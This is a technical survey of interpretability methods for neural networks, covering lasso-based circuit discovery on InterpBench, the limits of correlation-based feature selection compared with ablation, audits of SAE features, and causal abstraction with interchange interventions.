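Let x and e be independent with variance 1, let λ be 0.4, and use the average squared error. The only possible predictor of m is x. If w is the weight on x, the error is (1 − w)² + 1, and adding the penalty 0.4|w| puts the minimum at w = 0.8. For y, the predictors are x and m, and the lasso gives m a weight of 1.9 and x a weight of exactly 0, although x and y correlate at 0.71. This recovers the correct graph, x → m → y, but the penalty makes the weights smaller than their true values of 1 and 2.

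PC would delete the edge between x and m here, because y determines m. The lasso never conditions on a later feature when it predicts an earlier one.

### Training a transformer to contain a circuit

The test models come from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, the circuit began as a short program, which a compiler called Tracr turned into transformer weights. A compiled transformer follows its program exactly, but most of its weights are zero, unlike a trained network's. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to perform the same computation with more ordinary weights.

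One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". According to an annotated version of the benchmark on Hugging Face, its circuit uses the MLP in layer 0 to mark whether each token is "x" and one attention head in layer 1 to average the marks.

The new transformer's training combines three objectives. The first is to produce the correct output. The second is to respond as the compiled transformer does when an activation from another input is swapped into both. For example, when the input is "x a x a", swapping in the layer-0 MLP's output from "a a a x" should change the answer at the last token from 1/2 to 1/4.

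Under the third objective, swapping the activations of components outside the intended circuit should leave the answer at 1/2. When Gupta and colleagues omitted this objective, those components often affected the output.

For the 16 main tasks, Gupta and colleagues trained the models until they passed every such test on held-out data. It is less clear that the circuits hold under other interventions. In one task, the median component outside the circuit changed the output on 75% of inputs when it was set to zero. Gupta and colleagues accept that this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but zeroing can also push a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

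Each attention head or MLP is one node, and Gupta and colleagues merge a head's queries, keys and values when they score a graph. The input and output are apparently nodes too, because the two-component circuit above has four edges. The order of computation fixes the direction of every edge, so no method can reverse one, and SHD is the number of missed edges plus the number of false ones.

### What a distance of 3 means

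Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main tasks and on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). The methods look similar when averaged over all 17 tasks, but the counts of missed and false edges cover only the 16 main tasks. The table therefore shows the main tasks and IOI separately. The 16-task averages come from the individual results, and subtracting those results from the 17-task totals gives the approximate distance on IOI.

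| Method | SHD, 17 tasks | SHD, 16 tasks | SHD, IOI | Missed edges, 16 tasks | False edges, 16 tasks | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 12 | 2.23 | 0.85 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 2.19 | 16 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 2.35 | 16 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | 2.06 | 15 | not given | not given | about 60 s |
| Empty graph | unknown | 3.31 | unknown | 3.31 | 0 | none |

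EAP had the worst overall average but apparently did best on IOI, the largest model of the 17. The nonlinear version of CircuitLasso, which replaces the weighted sums with more flexible functions, had the lowest average but took longer than EAP-IG on most tasks.

An SHD near 3 is close to the score of an empty graph. The 16 main circuits have 53 edges in total, so a method that returned no edges would have an average SHD of 3.31. The linear CircuitLasso beat the empty graph on 11 tasks, tied on two and did worse on three. EAP was barely better than the empty graph on average.

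Random guessing would do much worse. *Add new models*, an update to the benchmark's files by iarcuschin, lists two layers with four heads each for most of the models it describes. A model of this size has 54 possible edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output. If every main model had this size, random graphs with the correct number of edges would have an average SHD of about 6. CircuitLasso therefore recovers real information about the circuits, but it found only 43% of the true edges, compared with 50% for EAP-IG and 33% for EAP. About three quarters of the edges it returned were correct.

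Many of the tasks are also too simple to test edges between components. Nine of the 16 circuits have only two edges, enough to connect one component to the input and the output. CircuitLasso found one of the two edges in seven of these circuits and neither in the other two. On five of the nine, each of the three methods missed exactly one edge. They may have missed the same edge each time, perhaps because the set-up prevented them from returning edges of that kind.

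The comparison with EAP is not very demanding either. Gupta and colleagues had already found that EAP does poorly on these models, possibly because training leaves them with very small gradients. Yin and colleagues didn't run ACDC, which performed about as well as EAP-IG in Gupta and colleagues' study.

CircuitLasso took a third as long as EAP-IG on average. For larger models, the advantage depends on how many locations the researcher records and how precisely the solver must fit the weights. When prompts are much shorter than the model is wide, Yin and colleagues estimate that CircuitLasso is cheaper if

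tokens per prompt > L(L − 1) / (24 S (2 + f) √ε)

where L is the number of locations, S the number of layers, f the ratio of the MLP's width to the model's, and ε the allowed error in the solution. For the 24 attention and MLP outputs of GPT-2 small, the threshold is about 3 tokens with ε = 0.01 and about 320 with ε = 0.000001. They describe the advantage as guaranteed, but the calculation omits constant factors, so it is only a rough guide.

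### Which edges the penalty keeps

Yin and colleagues claim to recover a "dependency skeleton", meaning which components influence which others, and they warn against reading the weights as causal effects. They argue that the skeleton is conservative because the penalty removes weak dependencies, whether these come from small real effects or from unrecorded causes.

The method can work without noise in the target, because a regression only needs the predictors to vary separately. In the example above, y has no noise, yet the lasso finds its cause because x and m vary separately. InterpBench may also be easier than a natural network. According to Gupta and colleagues, their training makes components outside the circuit constant over the task's inputs, and a constant component can't correlate with anything. A language model, by contrast, has many active features that are irrelevant to the task.

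When one feature copies another, the lasso may keep the wrong edge. Without e, m equals x, so the lasso can split a total weight of 1.8 between them in any way without changing the fit or the penalty. It will keep at least one edge into y, but we can't tell from the recordings which edge is real.

When paths cancel, the lasso drops real edges at a lower penalty λ. In the earlier hand-worked example, m = x + e and y = x − m + w, so the two paths from x to y cancel. With λ = 0.4, the lasso assigns 0.4 to x and −0.6 to m, keeping both edges. Once λ reaches 2/3, the edge from x disappears. An edge of the same strength from x, with no cancelling path, would remain until λ reached 2.

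A missing parent has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with an unrecorded cause, f and g share the cause u and neither affects the other, but the lasso keeps an edge from f to g until λ reaches 2. Any penalty large enough to remove this false edge also removes the real one from x to y. Yin and colleagues rescale the predictors to equal size before each regression, which changes the cutoffs to about 1.41 for the false edge and 0.59 for the real one, so the false edge still remains at larger penalties. The penalty removes weak associations, but an unrecorded cause can produce a strong one, so the skeleton isn't necessarily conservative.

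Simulations by Yi and colleagues fit this pattern. On random graphs of ten variables, NOTEARS had an average SHD of 1.5 when its assumptions held, 2.7 when paths cancelled and 8.5 when there were hidden confounders. PC averaged 12.4, 13.9 and 18.1 under the same conditions. These results use the best settings for each dataset, which a researcher could not choose without knowing the true graph.

### Variance can stand in for causes

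NOTEARS owed much of its success in simulations to the way researchers generated the data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, noticed that variance usually increases from cause to effect in such data, because each variable accumulates its ancestors' variance and adds its own noise. They define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that variance is uninformative. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulations.

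To measure how much this helps, they built a deliberately simple method called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses a lasso to predict each one from those before it. On the original data, it did about as well as NOTEARS and a related method, GOLEM. They then standardised the data, dividing each variable by its standard deviation, which leaves the causal graph unchanged. NOTEARS and the main version of GOLEM did far worse, and sortnregress could only order the variables at random.

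Yi and colleagues found the same drop in accuracy. Standardising the data raised the SHD of NOTEARS from 1.5 to 18.0, while PC stayed at 12.4. Nonlinear relations raised the SHD of NOTEARS to 19.0. If these graphs follow the usual convention of two edges per variable, they have 20 edges and an empty graph would have an SHD of 20, so NOTEARS recovered almost nothing once the variances were equal.

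Real data may not contain this pattern. Reisach and colleagues found a varsortability of 0.57, close to chance, in a set of protein measurements. Standardising simulated data doesn't remove every clue to the causal order. Suppose the first of four variables in a chain has variance 1, and each later variable equals the previous one plus independent noise with variance 1. The correlations between neighbours are then 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, so they increase in the causal direction even after rescaling.

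A transformer's residual stream resembles this chain, because each layer adds its output to what came before. If the outputs are roughly uncorrelated, the variance increases with depth. For example, if the stream starts with a variance of 1 and each of 12 layers adds 1, the final variance is 13. NOTEARS could then recover much of the layer order from the raw activations just by using this increase in variance, and a researcher might mistake the result for evidence that the algorithm can detect causes. Where a layer erases information and reduces the variance, NOTEARS would draw the arrows backwards for the same reason.

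Yin and colleagues argue that this criticism doesn't apply to CircuitLasso, and they are right about the direction of the edges. CircuitLasso resembles the second step of sortnregress, but it orders the variables by their place in the architecture instead of by their variances.

Scale can still affect which edges the lasso keeps. Reisach and colleagues note that this kind of penalty works properly only if the variables have comparable scales. Yin and colleagues describe rescaling the predictors but not the targets. If a predictor with variance 1 affects a target with a weight of 1, the edge disappears when λ reaches 2. In a later layer where the target's activations are ten times larger, the same relation has a weight of 10, and the edge remains until λ reaches 20. With one λ for the whole network, later layers could appear more densely connected just because their activations are larger.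 Standardising the targets as well would prevent this.

### Grammar features in GPT-2 small

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features, where they had no true graph to compare with. They ran GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a dataset in which linguists have marked each sentence as grammatical or not. An SAE gave 32,768 features for each of the 12 layers, and they averaged each feature's activation over the tokens in a sentence. They regressed each layer's features on those of the previous layer, and used the last layer's features to predict whether the sentence was grammatical.

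Each layer has almost four times as many features as there are sentences, so without a penalty many different sets of weights could fit the data perfectly. The final regression also predicts the linguists' judgement rather than anything GPT-2 small does, so the top of the graph describes a classifier trained on the model's features. That classifier was right on 95.7% of the training sentences but only 72.8% of the test sentences. With a penalty so strong that almost no weight remained, test accuracy was still 69.1%, presumably because most of the sentences are grammatical.

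Yin and colleagues traced paths back from the features with the largest weights. One path follows features for words ending in "-self" from layer 8 to layer 12. To check the label of the path's last feature, they replaced "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry" with words such as "him", and the feature's activation fell from 1.35 to 0. This test shows that the feature responds to the word, but it doesn't test any edge between features. The path could also be one direction that the residual stream carries forward unchanged, like the chain of panic features in GPT-2 small.

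Another edge runs from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to the layer-12 feature for "-self". Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. The order of the tokens also supports calling it spurious. In "He said that himself was hungry", the word "hungry" comes two tokens after "himself", so a hunger feature that fires on "hungry" can't affect the "-self" feature on "himself". Averaging over tokens discards their order, so the regression can't rule out the edge. Keeping a separate variable for each position would prevent this error but require many more variables.

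Yin and colleagues also tested their graph by removing features from GPT-2 small. The graph's faithfulness and completeness scores were similar to those of the intervention-based method behind SHIFT, and building it did not require an intervention for each edge. As with the components in Gemma 2, this tests the choice of features, not the links between them. The researchers also ablated individual edges by setting their weights to zero, but in the fitted regression. The result shows which edges the regression depends on, and GPT-2 small might not depend on the same ones.

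### Choosing features by their regression weights

The last experiment repeats the SHIFT test on biographies of professors and nurses. Yin and colleagues trained a sparse linear classifier on SAE features from a single layer and ranked the features by the size of their weights. They then inspected the top features by hand, zeroed the gender-related ones and retrained the classifier.

| Model | Runtime, SHIFT | Runtime, CircuitLasso | Accuracy, SHIFT | Accuracy, CircuitLasso | Worst group, SHIFT | Worst group, CircuitLasso |
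|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 356 s | 62 s | 93.1% | 94.2% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 477 s | 73 s | 94.2% | 95.1% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,056 s | 125 s | 96.0% | 96.9% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

CircuitLasso was six to eight times faster, counting retraining but not the time spent inspecting features, and it was slightly more accurate. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to editing the SAE features directly, and they don't present this as a test of circuit learning. The experiment uses only the weights from features to the label, not edges between features.

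Retraining accounts for much of the accuracy on the larger models. Without it, CircuitLasso reached 77.5% on Gemma 2 2B and 81.5% on Gemma 2 9B. Linear probing, a simpler baseline, reached 90.5% on the 2B model and 95.0% on the 9B model. It also trains a classifier on a small set of SAE features and sets irrelevant features to zero.

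## Ranking features by correlation compared with ablating them

The biography experiment ranked features by how well they predicted a label, then zeroed some of them. Researchers in many studies similarly find features by correlation in recordings, then ablate or steer the highest-scoring ones. Guo and colleagues ask whether any score computed from recordings can determine what such an intervention will do.

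Suppose two features, h₁ and h₂, have equal activations on every recorded prompt, and the model's output F always equals both. At least three functions fit these recordings perfectly, but they predict different results when an experimenter ablates h₁:

| Function | Output when h₁ = h₂ = 2 | Output after ablating h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| F = h₁ | 2 | 0 |
| F = h₂ | 2 | 2 |
| F = (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 2 | 1 |

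Every correlation, rank test and regression weight is the same whichever function the model actually computes, so none of them can predict the result of ablation. This is the copied-feature problem with the model's output in place of y.

### Why recordings leave the effect open

Guo and colleagues extend the example to any number of features. Let h be the vector of all activations at one layer, F(h) the output, and Δ(h) the change that an intervention makes to h. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt. Ablation subtracts the feature's own contribution, which varies from prompt to prompt. For small changes, the average effect on the output is

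α = average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

where ∇F is the gradient of the output. They call α the intervention's attribution, and it is the quantity that attribution patching computes.

Let V be the span of the differences between recorded activations, and let ū be the average of Δ(h). The proposition is that if ū lies outside V, the recordings are compatible with every value of α, positive or negative.

To prove it, pick one recorded activation h⁰ and a vector ζ perpendicular to V, and define

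G(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − h⁰)

For any recorded h, the difference h − h⁰ lies in V, so the added term is zero and G equals F. But the gradient of G is ∇F + ζ, so the attribution changes by ū · ζ. If ζ is t times the component of ū orthogonal to V, the attribution changes by t times that component's squared length, where t can be any number.

In the example, V is the line h₁ = h₂, and ζ is a multiple of (1, −1). Adding t(h₁ − h₂) to (h₁ + h₂)/2 gives h₁ when t = ½ and h₂ when t = −½. With t = 10, the function is 10.5h₁ − 9.5h₂. It still gives 2 when both features equal 2, but ablating h₁ would lower the output by 21.

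The result depends on the range of activations in the recordings. One more prompt, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, would show which of the three functions is correct, because they would output 2, 0 and 1. If one feature is an exact copy of the other, no such prompt exists. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the limit comes from the small number of prompts. They compare at most eleven at a time, so V has at most ten dimensions, while GPT-2's residual stream has 768 at each token. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering vector's length lay outside V, but with so few prompts that would be true of almost any vector. A large corpus could vary the activations in every direction, and then the proposition wouldn't apply. The recorded activations would still have to lie close enough together to show the slope of F.

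The proof also requires that F plus any linear function is still a possible function. A researcher who knew that the output ignores h₂ could rule out everything except F = h₁. Assuming only that F is linear wouldn't help, and neither would limiting how quickly its slope changes, because the added term has a constant slope. The possible functions include some that no language model computes, because the added term grows without limit and the output in these experiments is a log-probability, which can't exceed zero. This is a weak objection to the proof, because a bounded function could have the same slopes at the recorded activations. Knowing the weights leaves only one possible function, whose gradient a researcher can compute.

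### Three sources of error in a regression

A correlation only ranks features, but a regression also predicts the size of an effect: the slope of the output on a feature's activation, multiplied by the average change in that activation. Guo and colleagues prove that this prediction differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

regression prediction − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

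Each of their three examples isolates one term. Where x has two possible values, they are equally likely.

| Recorded activations | Output | Change | Regression prediction | α | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | Stein residual |
| h₁ always equals h₂ | h₂ | add 1 to h₁ | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Edit–gradient covariance |

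The Stein residual comes from curvature. A line through the two recorded points of x³, at x = −1 and x = 1, has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. The residual is zero if the output is linear, or if the activations are Gaussian and vary in every direction. SAE features don't meet the second condition because they are not Gaussian.

Omitting h₂ makes the regression mispredict the intervention's effect, because h₂ rises with h₁ in the recordings but the intervention changes only h₁. In a language model, the omitted variable can be the same feature at another token. If a feature is never active at the last token, a regression that uses only that token predicts that ablating the feature has no effect, even if ablating it at earlier tokens changes the answer.

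The covariance term matters when an intervention changes the feature more on some prompts than on others. In the last example, the slope of the output is 0 when x = 0 and 1 when x = 2, so ablation changes the feature only where the output is most sensitive to it. The regression prediction doesn't account for this because it multiplies an average change of −1 by a slope of 0.5. The covariance term is zero for steering, which changes the feature by the same amount on every prompt. The term can be large when ablating features that are rarely active.

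In the same example, the regression correctly predicts the effect of the ablation. The output falls from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The attribution is wrong because it extends the slope at x = 2 to x = 0. When the two predictions differ, it therefore takes a real intervention to show which one is better.

### Testing both predictions on four models

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a residual-stream SAE at one layer. They used eleven tasks, including naming capitals and occupations, giving antonyms, identifying the indirect object, and adding and subtracting. They chose candidate features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task.

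They fitted the regressions within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Without this grouping, the regressions would mostly have reflected differences in answer and length, which accounted for 63% to 82% of the typical coefficient. The groups were small as a result, with three to eleven prompts each in the main analyses.

Guo and colleagues chose some candidates with FDFI, a method that scores a feature's importance from recordings while accounting for its correlations with other features. For these candidates, the attribution of steering was typically 3% to 5% of the regression coefficient. For features chosen for their large coefficients, they also steered the model by a small amount. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the measured response per unit of steering, while the attribution matched that response almost exactly. This is expected because the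 attribution is a gradient, which is by definition the response to a very small change.

Larger steps are a better test. When the step equalled the feature's highest activation on the evaluation prompts, the attribution was still closer than the coefficient for at least 98% of the FDFI candidates. When the step was five times that size, the attribution was off by more than half its own value for 65% to 74% of them.

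The noise that small samples add to regression coefficients doesn't explain the gap in size between the coefficients and the attributions. In all 20,000 simulations in which the two differed only by noise, the typical gap was smaller than the real one. Noise could explain most of the disagreements about sign, though. Among FDFI candidates for which both estimates differed reliably from zero, 27 of 141 had opposite signs.

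The researchers then ablated one feature at a time, at every token except the first. Errors in the table are averages, measured in standard deviations of the log-probability. The "nearby gradient" is the average gradient over the other prompts in the same group.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, regression | Error, gradient | Error, nearby gradient | Error, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
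| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.308 |

The regression appears to do worse than chance because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and this regression used only the last token. The error columns give a fairer comparison, and the gradient's error is still much lower. The nearby gradient keeps most of this advantage, even though it contains no information from the prompt under test.

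Regressions on activations averaged over all tokens rarely predicted zero. They still overstated the attribution, which was typically 6% to 30% of the predicted value, and they predicted a different sign in 16% to 54% of cases. Missing tokens therefore explained only part of the error.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this only to 35.3%. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although that ablation changed the activations by only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results. Their selection rule required gradient-based selection to have done better on that task, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

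### Choosing sets of features to ablate

Guo and colleagues used each of six rules to select up to ten features per task, then ablated each set on prompts that the gradient rule had not used. The gradient rule picked the set with the largest total attribution. For each alternative rule, the table shows how much larger the gradient rule's average effect was across 28 combinations of model and task.

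| Alternative rule | Advantage of the gradient rule | Combinations in which it had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regression coefficient | 1.06 | 28 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 |
| Difference between class means | 0.72 | 24 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 |

The comparison somewhat favours the gradient rule, which selects features whose effects add up in one direction. The simple scores rank features by absolute size, so a set can include features whose opposite effects cancel. The features with the largest coefficients also tended to be inactive on the test prompts, so there was little activation to ablate.

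FDFI is the most interesting alternative, since it also uses only recordings. Its sets had larger effects than the gradient rule's on Gemma 2 2B, and the 95% interval for the overall difference ran from −0.18 to 1.44, so the experiment doesn't establish that gradients choose better sets than FDFI does. This is consistent with the proposition, under which a score can't guarantee the effect of an intervention but may still be a good guide to where the large effects are.

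All these experiments measure effects on the model's answer, not on other features. The algebra would also apply if F were the input to a later feature before the threshold is applied, so a regression weight between two features, such as one of CircuitLasso's, has the same three sources of error. Guo and colleagues didn't measure the size of those errors. A gradient would avoid these errors for small changes, but it can miss an edge that only a larger change reveals, as with the OR gate.

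### Audits of well-matched features

Researchers also judge SAE features by how closely their decoder directions match a known concept. The inert matches in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* came from a small artificial network. The paper's headline figure, that up to 77% of matched features were inert, comes from a deliberately poor SAE, where 17 of 22 matches were inert. The paper identifies only one of those 17 as having a cosine above its own cutoff of 0.90. A second audit used retrained SAEs and counted only matches above the cutoff. It found that 3 of 18 matches were inert in the poor SAE. The good SAE had two inert matches in both audits.

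Both failures in the good SAE occurred because the network had stored two concepts in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE had learned a single feature for that axis. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so this one was active for the first concept and inactive for the second, although its direction matched both almost perfectly. Ablating it when the second concept was present did nothing, because its activation was already zero. But forcing it to a negative value produced the second concept, with more than 200 times as much effect on that concept as on the others. A null result from ablation therefore doesn't show that a direction is useless for steering.

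The same audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 small covered 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. Only seven had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those seven features was inactive when its concept was present. The share of matched features that are inactive is very uncertain because it is based on seven matches from one layer. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

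Results are more encouraging for simple features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested features whose decoder directions pointed towards the embedding of a single token. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, ablating these features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating random features of similar strength in 178 of 208 layers. Some of this effect comes from how the features were selected, because subtracting a vector that resembles a token's embedding can lower that token's logit directly. When Cho and colleagues compared the features with others equally similar to token embeddings, the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

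Most of the effects were small. Ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 in 58% of features for numbers but only 13% of those for ordinary nouns. The results also varied between families of SAEs. Cho and colleagues read next-token scores directly from the layer where they had removed the feature, and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its original value. It did for 96% to 98% of features in LlamaScope SAEs, compared with 62% to 71% in Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2. They attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained, but they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, so the language models could be responsible. On Gemma 2 2B, two families of SAEs gave almost the same result, 71% and 68%.

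### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

These findings fit a more general argument by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They want interpretability researchers to state exactly what quantity a claim is about, and to check whether their evidence can determine it. They use Pearl's hierarchy of observations, interventions and counterfactuals, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

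| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from that layer | Whether the model uses those activations to refuse |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
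| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Evidence of the right kind may still fit several explanations. For example, many SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different features, so a low training loss doesn't show that the features are the right ones. Joshi and colleagues recommend methods with proofs of what they can recover. One of these, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. It recovers the concepts up to order and scale if they vary separately enough, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Recovering a concept also doesn't show that the model computes with it. Joshi and colleagues say that showing this requires an intervention.

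They also examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that 53.5% used language that could imply more than the method supported. A language model did the main labelling, and other models agreed with it only moderately. The count also depends on the labelling scheme, which treats "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that something is decodable. Excluding claims that counted only because of such conventions reduced the figure to 47%. The survey suggests that papers often word their claims loosely, but it doesn't show that their findings are false.

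Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without additional supervision, which seems too strict for neural networks. A researcher can run a deterministic network twice on the same prompt and change one activation in the second run, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, other heads compensated, so the counterfactual output without the name movers depends on whether those other heads are allowed to respond. Joshi and colleagues recognise this problem and list when patching gives a true counterfactual as an open question.

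Joshi and colleagues also reply to two rival views. Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability by the transformations that should leave an explanation unchanged, such as rewriting the activations in different coordinates. Joshi and colleagues consider this compatible with their own approach but object that it doesn't yet explain how particular methods fail. Nanda and colleagues argue, more pragmatically, that researchers should choose test tasks that resemble their real goals and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if the test rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They point to classifiers built on SAE features that lost accuracy when the data changed.

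The pragmatic view is stronger where a researcher can collect the relevant prompts, because running an intervention on new prompts, as Guo and colleagues did, is simpler than proving that its effect must carry over to them. A proof would be more valuable for prompts that nobody can collect in advance, such as future jailbreaks, but it would rest on assumptions about those prompts that are just as hard to check.

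## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

An intervention on one feature shows what that feature affects, but researchers often want to know what procedure the whole network follows. Causal abstraction lets them test a hypothesis about that procedure. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to some of the network's activations, and checks whether corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network give the same results. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory, and the Stanford AI Lab introduces it with a network that adds three numbers.

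### Swapping an intermediate sum

Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and always outputs their total. One hypothesis is that it works in two steps:

S = a + b

output = S + c

and that a hidden neuron, h, holds the value of S. To test this, the researcher chooses a base input, [1, 3, 5], and a source input, [4, 5, 6]. In the algorithm, S is 4 on the base and 9 on the source. Running the algorithm on the base with S set to 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14.

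The researcher then makes the same change in the network by running it on the base but replacing h with its value on the source. This is an interchange intervention. It works like activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact result. The prediction here, 14, is not the total of either input, so the network can't match it by giving its normal answer to either one.

Now take a second network, which also adds correctly but starts with the other pair, so that h = b + c. The same swap gives 1 + 11 = 12. Input–output behaviour can't separate the two networks, because both always give the right total. The table shows four swaps into the base [1, 3, 5]:

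| Source | Algorithm | Network with h = a + b | Network with h = b + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5, 6] | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| [2, 2, 6] | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| [7, 1, 1] | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| [0, 9, 2] | 14 | 14 | 12 |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. It is 100% for the first network and 25% for the second. A single successful swap is weak evidence, because the second network's one match is a coincidence that happens whenever c exceeds a by the same amount in the base and the source.

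### The definition

Geiger and colleagues define abstraction as a relation between two causal models, a detailed one (the network) and a simpler one (the algorithm). Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a group of variables in the network, and the groups don't overlap. A function translates the activations in each group into a value of the matching variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating its activations gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it.

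The translation discards detail by leaving out some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and treating different activations as the same value. In the adder, for example, every activation that stands for S = 4 counts as one value, whether the inputs were 1 and 3 or 2 and 2.

The strict definition covers every intervention on the algorithm. Researchers usually test only values that some input produces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) calls this weaker requirement input-restricted. IIA measures how close a network comes to meeting this requirement on a sample of inputs.

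### Learning which direction to swap

Often no single neuron holds the variable. Suppose the adder has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 2S + c

h₂ = 2S − c

output = (3h₁ − h₂) / 4

The neurons are (13, 3) on the base and (24, 12) on the source. Swapping only h₁ gives an output of 17.25, and swapping only h₂ gives 6.75. The algorithm predicts 14, so neither neuron corresponds to S. But the average of the two neurons is always 2S, and half their difference is always c. Taking the average from the source (18) and half the difference from the base (5) sets the neurons to 23 and 13. The output is then (69 − 13) / 4 = 14, as predicted.

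Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns such directions automatically. For one direction, with unit vector v, the swap is

ĥ = h(base) + v (v · (h(source) − h(base)))

where v = (1, 1)/√2 in the example. To swap several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the activation vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only the rotation, using gradient descent to make the network's output after each swap match the algorithm's. Researchers then measure IIA on new pairs of inputs.

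Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied DAS to indirect object identification in GPT-2. Their algorithm determines whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, then outputs the other name. They searched the activations at the last token for a single direction that encodes this position. In the residual stream after layer 8, the best direction had an IIA of 70%. The same procedure reached about 11% just before that layer, 48% in the output of its attention heads and 4% inside its MLP, so the layer's attention heads seem to add most of the information.

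This agrees with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, in which heads 8.6 and 8.10 help carry the position signal. However, no single head in layer 8 had an IIA above zero, and 8.6 and 8.10 together stayed below 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the heads. The measure may partly explain the low scores, because a swap counts as a success only if the model's answer changes to the other name, so a head that moves the logits halfway towards that change scores zero.

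### Testing a graph instead of inferring one

PC and CircuitLasso produce a graph from recordings, whereas causal abstraction scores a graph that the researcher has to propose. Like other intervention methods, the test needs neither noise nor the faithfulness assumption, and copied features and unrecorded causes don't distort its result. Each variable can also be a whole group of activations, so a graph may need only three nodes where a graph of SAE features would need hundreds of thousands.

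However, a low score doesn't indicate which graph would be better. The number of possible alignments is enormous, as the Stanford AI Lab points out, because a variable could match any part of a layer or any combination of parts. Before DAS, the lab's researchers narrowed the choice by training classifiers on recorded activations and by measuring how much each activation contributed to the output. Observational methods can likewise suggest hypotheses to test with interchange interventions.

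Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, automated more of the search. They look for operations, which are rules that turn one internal state into another. If a single fitted rule predicts what happens at two places, they treat both as carrying out the same operation. They began with transformers compiled from known programs, and gave the method 12 unlabelled examples of operations that rearrange a sequence, such as reversing it. The method correctly decided whether the operations were the same for all 66 pairs of examples, while comparing which attention heads were involved was right for only 33.

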